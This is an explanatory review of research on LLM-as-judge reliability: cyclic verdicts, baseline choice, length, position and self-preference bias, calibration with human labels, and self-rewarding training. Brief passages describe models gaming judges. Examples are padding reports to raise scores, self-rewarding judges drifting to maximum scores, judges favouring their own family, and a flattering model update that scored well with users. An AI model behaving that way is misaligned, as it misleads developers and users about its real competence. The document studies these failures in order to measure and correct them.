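Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed a cycle. Between a third and two thirds of the documents contained at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was assessing. Gupta and Kumar see this as widespread inconsistency, but it is less alarming given that eight summaries form 56 trios, so even a 2% rate means more than one cycle per document on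 average. Adjusting the rankings to remove cycles didn't consistently bring them closer to human rankings.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates of cyclic verdicts. Its judges, which included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared summaries of similar length by four models. Zarei and colleagues counted only trios in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and 0% to 1.7% of these were cyclic. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 trios qualified, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In the others, at least one verdict changed when the summaries swapped places.

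For closely matched texts, the more common problem is that the judge has no stable preference. Such verdicts add noise to an acceptance test but don't by themselves create a cycle in the chain of versions. The two sets of low rates come from judging summaries, and none of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, so the rate for essays or advice could be higher or lower.

### Baselines and tournaments

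Comparing every version with one fixed opponent avoids relying on a chain of comparisons between successive versions, but the choice of opponent affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

Besides intransitivity, a baseline that is too strong can also distort rankings. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 baselines with five judges on 750 prompts, 250 of which asked for creative writing. They compared the ranking from each baseline with one based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking had 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order when the baseline was a middling model, Gemma 3 27B, and 21 when it was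 the top model, o3. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Version 0 becomes less useful as a permanent opponent as the system improves. If each version beats its predecessor 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that after twenty steps the latest version will win 98% of its comparisons with version 0, so further improvement barely changes the score. Developers can then switch to a saved version from the middle of the chain as the opponent.

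In a round-robin tournament, every model is compared with every other, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. After a correction for length, the rank correlation was 96.4%. The gain was small because the usual method, which compares every model with one baseline, already reached 95.0%.

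A round-robin requires many more matches as the list of models grows. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which resembles chess tournaments that pair players with similar records. A new model first plays an opponent near the middle of the ranking. SWIM then updates the new model's rating, chooses an opponent near its estimated place, and repeats these steps to narrow the range. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes five matches instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a full round-robin.

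A tournament produces a ranking even when the preferences contain a cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, with enough data, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate against the pool. The ranking therefore depends on which versions are in the pool. Suppose A, B and C form the earlier cycle, and each beats one of the others 67% of the time. All three then average 50%. If developers add a near-copy of A, B has two opponents that it usually beats and rises to 56%, while C falls to 44%. B now ranks first, though none of the three has changed. A pool of saved versions often contains such near-copies, so developers should space the versions out or give similar ones less weight.

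### Separating progress from circling

Developers can also measure how much of a lead is circular. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a result from game theory that splits preferences into two parts:

lead of A over B = (strength of A − strength of B) + cyclic part.

One version's lead over another is measured in log-odds, or equivalently in Elo points. A version's strength is its average lead over the pool, and the cyclic part of the leads averages to zero for every version.

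Suppose version 1 beats version 0 and version 2 beats version 1, both 60% of the time, but versions 2 and 0 are even. Each step is a lead of about 70 Elo points. If each version's strength is its average lead over all three versions, counting a tie with itself, the strengths of versions 0, 1 and 2 are −23, 0 and 23. So 23 points of each step are transitive progress and the other 47 are cyclic. Between versions 0 and 2, the two transitive gains add up to 47 points and the cyclic part subtracts 47, which leaves the observed tie. As in a tournament, the split depends on which versions are included. Narrow progress, like that in the poetry example, also produces a cyclic part, even without an outright cycle.

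Huang and colleagues trained a model with both parts to predict people's preferences. It beat a plain Bradley-Terry model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by 1.23% in one case. The small gain suggests that a single score captures most of what these models can learn about preferences, although some cycles may be too hard to learn.

Xu and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who compared the structure of real games to a spinning top. The top is widest at middling skill, where many styles of play beat one another in circles, and narrow at very low and very high skill. It plausibly narrows at high skill because an expert has to cope with every style. If writing has the same structure, a chain is most likely to circle partway through, and a test of only its early steps would miss this. But the circles may persist in writing even at high skill, because readers can go on disagreeing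 about style however good the writers become.

### Preference training that doesn't settle

Cycles can affect the training itself as well as the test. Chen and colleagues studied repeated preference training, in which the current version writes answers, people or models compare them, and the next version learns from the verdicts. In their main model of this process, the probability that the next version gives an answer is proportional to

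(current probability)^α × (reference probability)^(1 − α) × e^(β × win rate).

The reference is a fixed model, and α sets how closely training ties the next version to the current version instead of the reference. A larger β makes the update more aggressive. The win rate is how often, on average, the answer beats the answers in the training data. A share λ of those answers comes from the current version, and the rest comes from an older, fixed source.

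Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a, and that the reference and the older source choose equally among them. Chen and colleagues prove that training started near an equal mix never settles if

α² + a²β²λ² / 3 > 1.

A win rate of 67% makes a equal to 1/6. With α at 0.5 and β at 12, the left side is 1.58 if all the data comes from the current version, and training keeps oscillating. If only a quarter of the data does, the left side falls to 0.33, and a separate theorem guarantees that training settles from any starting point. Older data therefore stabilises training, but only together with a fixed reference. If α is 1, the system oscillates for any positive β and λ.

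In this last case, where α and λ are both 1, each update shifts probability towards the answers that did best against the current version. Each new version therefore beats its predecessor on average in a head-to-head test, even though the system is circling.

Chen and colleagues also applied their formula to human ratings of real answers. They compared each pair of answers to a prompt by their ratings on one randomly chosen quality. After filtering, 118 sets of four answers were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive. On the cyclic sets, larger values of α or βλ led to wider swings on average. They calculated these updates rather than training language models, and choosing a quality at random for each pair probably produced more cycles than a consistent judge would. The experiment therefore shows that circling is possible with realistic ratings, but it doesn't show that circling is common.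 On the strongly transitive sets, training settled, but aggressive settings made the system give almost the same answer every time.

### A policy that no rival beats

If preferences really are cyclic, no single answer is best, and some researchers therefore change the goal. In Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Google DeepMind, two models play a game in which each tries to give the answers that people prefer. The goal is the policy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

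maximise, over policies, the minimum over rivals of P(policy beats rival).

Any policy ties with a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. A policy that no rival beats more than half the time is a Nash equilibrium. For the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it gives A, wins 67% of the time with B and wins 33% with C, for an average of 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two different answers tie, the equilibrium always gives the answer that beats every other by a majority if there is one, and otherwise mixes answers.

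Ordinary training doesn't reliably reach this goal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, explain that with the usual updates the latest version keeps circling the equilibrium, and only the average of all versions approaches it. Using that average would mean storing every version and running them together. Their remedy works in stages:

1. Choose a reference model and train with a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty makes the latest version settle.
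2. Make the settled version the new reference.
3. Repeat. Wang and colleagues prove that the settled versions approach the equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty.

The same idea gives developers a stricter acceptance test, in which they compare a candidate with every saved version and look at its lowest win rate. In the earlier chain that lost 0.05 on every quality at each step, the last version beats its predecessor but would fail this test because it loses to the original on every quality.

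A policy can be unbeaten without being competent. A mixed policy makes sense for letters of condolence, where a cycle may reflect differences in taste. But if three answers about a medicine dose form a cycle, at most one of them is right, so giving each a third of the time doesn't solve the problem, and the cycle is a reason to distrust the judge.

### A test on a real chain

Published chains of judged training are too short for the ten-step match. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that two methods scored lower on a fixed benchmark in their third round, and in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), self-rewarding training took four rounds to peak. Comparing a version with its predecessor is most informative at such a point. If the version wins while its score against a fixed opponent falls, the wins have stopped adding up to progress on at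 least one of the two measures.

To settle whether successive wins add up to progress in writing or advice, developers would need to save every version from a chain of at least ten steps and compare every pair. Ten steps give eleven versions, which form 55 pairs. Judging each pair on 400 fresh prompts, in both orders, takes 44,000 verdicts, about a twentieth of the number that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected. A frozen control would show the effect of noise. Adding a second judge, and having people judge a sample of the prompts, would show whether any cycle comes from the versions themselves or only from one judge's way of comparing them.

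If the gains add up, the win rate should grow with the number of steps between versions. When each version beats its predecessor 55% of the time, it should beat the version five steps back about 73% of the time and the one ten steps back about 88%. If the rate stays near 55% at every distance, developers should check whether the gains come from a few kinds of prompt. If it rises and then falls back towards 50%, later steps are undoing earlier gains, as measured by the judge, even though each step passed its test.

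## Whether judges reward competence or something else

A long chain of wins shows that a judge prefers later versions to earlier ones, but the reason may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. A candidate is no better than its predecessor, but its answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. Its win rate is then

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56.

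As in the earlier example of a length-biased judge, more comparisons don't correct the bias. Increasing them from 400 to 10,000 narrows the margin of error from five percentage points to one, but the estimate is still centered on the wrong figure.

The same judge can also hide progress. If training had made the candidate more concise, so that its answer was longer in only 30% of pairs, an equally good candidate would win 44% of the time, and a slightly better one could still win less than half the time.

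### Position, length and self-preference

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured three biases in twelve judge models from 2024 and 2025. People had compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and picked a winner or a tie on five criteria, including relevance, truthfulness and overall quality. The judges then compared the same pairs.

Position bias was widespread. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. On average, they chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped places. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more consistent, at 83.2% and 87.4%.

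Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. For overall quality, the judges showed no extra preference for the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers also differed in content, so some of this gap may not be due to length.

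Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own answers or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, and in nine the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. The bias varied within a model family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0. The bias was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective criteria. In a bootstrapping step, both versions usually come from one family, so a related judge may favour them equally. But the comparison becomes unfair if training has brought the candidate closer to the judge's style.

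Using several judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human one. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Some of the disagreements with people may be human errors, since one person labelled each pair and another only reviewed the label.

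### What swapping the order removes

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts. If the judge picks the first answer both times, each version gets half a point. This stops position from favouring either version, but the resulting tie doesn't show which answer is better.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such contradictions are common with long texts. On pairs of creative pieces, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 46.0% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 in only 10.6%. If a judge contradicts itself on 62% of pairs and prefers the candidate on 60% of the rest, developers need about 150 usable verdicts to detect that lead, which takes about 400 pairs, each judged twice.

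Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's length bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), judges looked for the five best answers in sets of 30. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as ordinary win-counting.

### Why comparisons alone can't separate length from quality

To correct for length, researchers often add it to the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has an unknown quality θ and a known length x, and the model becomes

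log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + κ.

Here c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. The method estimates all the unknowns from the verdicts, then ranks the answers by θ alone.

Xu and colleagues prove that this can't work without further information. Suppose a long answer has x = 1 and a short one has x = 0. If the judge prefers the long one 69% of the time, its log-odds of winning are 0.8, ignoring κ. The long answer may be better by 0.8 with no length bias, equally good with a bias of 0.8, or worse by 0.5 with a bias of 1.3. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. Adding more answers doesn't help, because each has its own unknown quality. In general, lowering c by any amount and raising every θ by that amount times the answer's length leaves every prediction unchanged.

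Xu and colleagues also confirmed the proof on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed c and refitted the qualities, the model fitted exactly as well as before. Sets with up to 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about c. Position bias, κ, can be measured, however, because the judge sees the same two answers in both orders, so their position changes while their quality stays fixed.

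Software that corrects for length still produces a value for c because its designers build in an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Under that assumption, any part of an answer's apparent quality that rises with length must be bias.

Developers who compare two versions can avoid modeling each answer's quality separately by checking whether the candidate wins more often on prompts where its answer is longer. In the opening example, it wins 65% of those and 35% of the others, and correcting for length would lower its overall win rate from 56% to 50%. But an unbiased judge would give the same verdicts if it found the longer answer better 65% of the time, perhaps because that answer covered more of the question. The candidate's 56% would then be real progress.

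### Where length correction helps and where it hurts

Whether a correction helps depends on whether length really is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues report examples of both kinds.

| Answers | What was measured | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs designed to mislead | agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
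| SummEval, news summaries | share of the best answers found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, answers to general prompts | share of the best answers found | 58% | 52% |

In the misleading pairs, the worse answer was made to look attractive. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. Correction removed most of these mistakes, but it used the human labels, so the result shows only what is possible when developers already know that length is misleading. Longer summaries tended to be better, so correction discarded useful evidence there. Nectar is a weaker example because GPT-4 ranked its answers and may have ranked longer ones too highly. In a simulation, correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and did harm once the correlation passed about 0.45.

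The need for correction also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then padded some with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Correction raised the share of the best answers that five inexpensive judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all the best answers without correction, though each judged only a few sets.

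One way to measure length bias directly is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Because the quality is the same, any consistent preference reflects length. Forty such pairs gave a clear estimate of c. It is harder to keep the content the same for advice, because an extra sentence of explanation may improve a recommendation by making it easier to follow.

Alternatively, developers can collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in Xu and colleagues' trials. But with 40 verdicts, it allowed a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

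### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

Instructing the judge to ignore length, formatting and citations takes less work. However, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows that such instructions can remove both a bias and the judge's ability to detect real differences.

Judges first compared pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and citation marks. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Stricter instructions turned most of these preferences into ties, which is the right verdict when the content is the same.

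In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two people, judging independently, both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time. Told to put correctness first, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, which Zhao and colleagues used as a stress test rather than a recommendation, Claude chose it 11% of the time and GPT-5.5 2%.

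The judges still recognised wrong conclusions at least 93% of the time, so a check using only obvious errors would have missed the damage. This matters for bootstrapping because one step is more likely to make reasoning slightly fuller than to correct wrong answers. Paired tests discard ties, so a real improvement could fail the test if too few prompts produce a clear winner.

Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost verdicts with a two-stage procedure. A model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support. The judge then compares the two records. This cost more than five times as much as a single judgement with GPT-5.5. Because the record notes what is missing, the first stage may do part of the judging.

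### Calibration on human labels

Developers can correct a judge's error by having people label a random sample of the pairs it compared. Suppose the judge favours the candidate in 56% of 10,000 pairs, and people label 400 of them. On those 400, the judge favours the candidate 57% of the time and people favour it 51% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by about six points, and the corrected rate is 50%. Developers can make this correction without knowing whether length, position or something else caused the error.

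Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, treat the related problem of estimating how often a system fails. If θ is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share of answers equal to

θ × (share of failures it catches) + (1 − θ) × (share of good answers it wrongly flags).

If a judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of good answers and flags 24% of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. This result is sensitive to the judge's error rates, and if the judge actually flags 15% of good answers, the failure rate is only about 14%. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels support. Their best version, which treats cases differently according to the judge's confidence, reduced the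 average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

Developers have to measure the judge's errors separately for each version. Suppose both versions fail 20% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of the predecessor's failures but only 60% of the candidate's, because the candidate's are subtler. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of each version's good answers, it flags 24% of the predecessor's answers and 20% of the candidate's. Developers who corrected both figures using error rates measured only on the predecessor would wrongly conclude that the candidate fails less often.

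*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a different method, which needs no human labels. It measures how far a judge's scores move when only something irrelevant changes, such as formatting. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such a change will rarely shift them by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers biases of the size that developers measured. The method reduces false precision in the scores without making them correct.

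### How many human labels a judge can save

Feuer and colleagues cite *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, in which Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels developers need.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gets ten verdicts wrong. In the best case for the developers, the judge rejects ten correct answers along with all ten wrong ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, so only the 20 it rejects are uncertain, and half of those are wrong. The variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. The number of randomly chosen human labels needed for a given precision falls in the same proportion, by 44%. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between accepting wrong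 answers and rejecting correct ones, the number falls by only 20%.

Each bootstrapping step is meant to produce a candidate better than its predecessor, so when the predecessor is the judge, even unlimited verdicts from it can't replace more than half of the human work.

For preferences between two versions, the share of human labels a judge can save depends on how often it agrees with people. If people and the judge both choose each version about half the time and agree at rate a, unlimited judge verdicts reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction (2a − 1)².

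| Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

Without a judge, developers need about 1,070 human verdicts to estimate a win rate near 50% to within three points. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time reduces this to about 680, and one that agrees 60% of the time reduces it to about 1,020.

### Judges of writing

In writing, developers first have to decide whose verdict the judge should match. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) studied 101 readers' ratings of 1,471 stories by people and by AI. The study described each story by 17 measurable features, trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences, and grouped readers by which features mattered most to their choices. This produced one group of mostly lay readers and one of mostly experts, although the grouping didn't use information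 about expertise. The mostly lay group gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and changes of feeling.

Readers' preference for AI stories ranged from 57.6% in a dataset rated by business students to 2.2% in one rated by literary professionals. Expertise doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AI models and the human writers also differed. The students read synopses by average writers, while the professionals read stories from *The New Yorker*. But readers value different things, so a step can improve a system's writing for one audience and not for another. A single win rate doesn't show this unless developers say which readers the judge represents.

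In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often models prefer the same creative writing as trained human annotators. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, from poems to advertisements, with obvious errors and large differences in length screened out. For each pair, at least two of three annotators had to prefer the same text. Fourteen language models acting as judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reached 68.7% in English, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than others.

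Specially trained judges did not always do better. Four that output only a score averaged 52.7%. One small model trained to write out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two similar models got between 50% and 63%. A model can therefore match annotators' taste, but developers can't assume that it does from the type of judge it is.

Newer general models have not clearly closed the gap. On a sample of the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that judges including GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 averaged about 58% accuracy, with a best result of 63.9%. By the formula above, a judge with 58% agreement saves under 3% of the human labels.

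A report can also impress a judge by being long. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that models process), but only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. A model judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A candidate that learns to cover more background would get higher scores from such a judge without answering the question any better.

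Agreement between model judges and people also varies with the quality being judged, so a judge that is reliable on a story's structure may not be reliable on its originality. In Singh, Eyasir and colleagues' *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), six models wrote stories after receiving all the requirements at once or a few at a time. Model judges and three human raters both found the all-at-once stories better structured, by about half a point on a five-point scale. On originality, the model judges preferred the incremental stories by 0.08 points, while people preferred the all-at-once stories by 0.19. The human result on originality is compatible with no difference, and people rated only 50 of the 960 pairs.

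In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers assess individual expressions in fiction. The leading models were much better than chance at finding expressions the writers considered original, but had more trouble spotting ones that didn't fit their context. On a separate dataset, a model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than a count of how rarely phrases appear elsewhere. Asking a judge about one specific property of a short passage may therefore work better than asking which of two whole texts is best.

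### Judges of research proposals

A research proposal is hard to judge because its value depends on work that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. It may also have been lucky, since it was the best of several. The human score shows that the experts' labels are not arbitrary, but also that competent people often disagree about proposals, so a perfect score would be the wrong target.

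Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it. General progress in AI had not produced better judges on this test, even though AI was by then solving famous problems in mathematics. One possible explanation is that proofs, unlike choices between proposals, can be checked during training. A score somewhat below 50% on so few pairs could be bad luck, so it isn't good evidence that the newest model is worse than its predecessors.

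### Models that train on their own verdicts

Kenton and colleagues' experiments showed that judge bias does more damage when developers also train a system on the judge's verdicts. In the most direct version, one model both writes and judges the answers.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), whose win rates appear in the previous section, was an early example. The model seemed to become a slightly better judge as well as a better writer. Its verdicts agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time in the first version, 80.4% in the second and 81.7% in the third. Over those versions, its answers grew from an average of 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. GPT-4, which judged the versions against one another, tends to favour longer answers, so we can't tell from the comparisons how much of each win came from better content and how much from length.

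Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, deliberately tried to improve a model's judging. The model wrote answers, scored them out of five, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was better. It trained on the comparisons between answers and those between judgements. When scores were close, the researchers chose the shorter answers to keep the model's answers from growing ever longer. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, the model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

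When the model compared two verdicts, it increasingly chose the one that gave the higher score, and its scores drifted towards the maximum of five. An answer's score could therefore rise from one version of the model to the next even if the answer was no better. Scores bunched near the maximum also make it hard to tell a good answer from a very good one.

The model's win rate with an outside judge still rose, so this kind of drift doesn't always stop progress. But the loop can't detect a bias that the writer and the judge share, such as the preference for confident answers described earlier. An outside judge helps only if its biases differ, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from different families agreed about as much as judges from the same family did.

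### What agreement with people shows

The main defence of model judges is that strong ones match human preferences well in many settings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general questions, about as often as people agreed with one another. Rankings by model judges also correlate closely with rankings from human votes, as in the tournaments described earlier. This is good evidence that a model judge can predict which of two quite different models people will like better.

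A judge's overall agreement with people is weaker evidence about a single step. Suppose people would split evenly between a candidate and its predecessor, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of pairs. If its disagreements are random, half of them favour each version and the candidate's win rate is 50%. If they all favour the candidate, its win rate is 70%. Even with 95% agreement, disagreements that all favour the candidate would give it a win rate of 55%, the level of AlphaGo Zero's acceptance threshold. Developers need to know which version the disagreements favour in the particular pair they are comparing. They can't learn this from a high overall rate of agreement measured on other models, or from a correct ranking of models that differ much more than two successive versions do.

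Even if the judge agreed perfectly with people, that would show only that it predicts what they prefer, and the flattering GPT-4o update did well on user preference. For questions about medicine or tax, developers learn more about competence by checking the judge against specialists who have worked out the right answer than against a larger group of people who say which reply they like.
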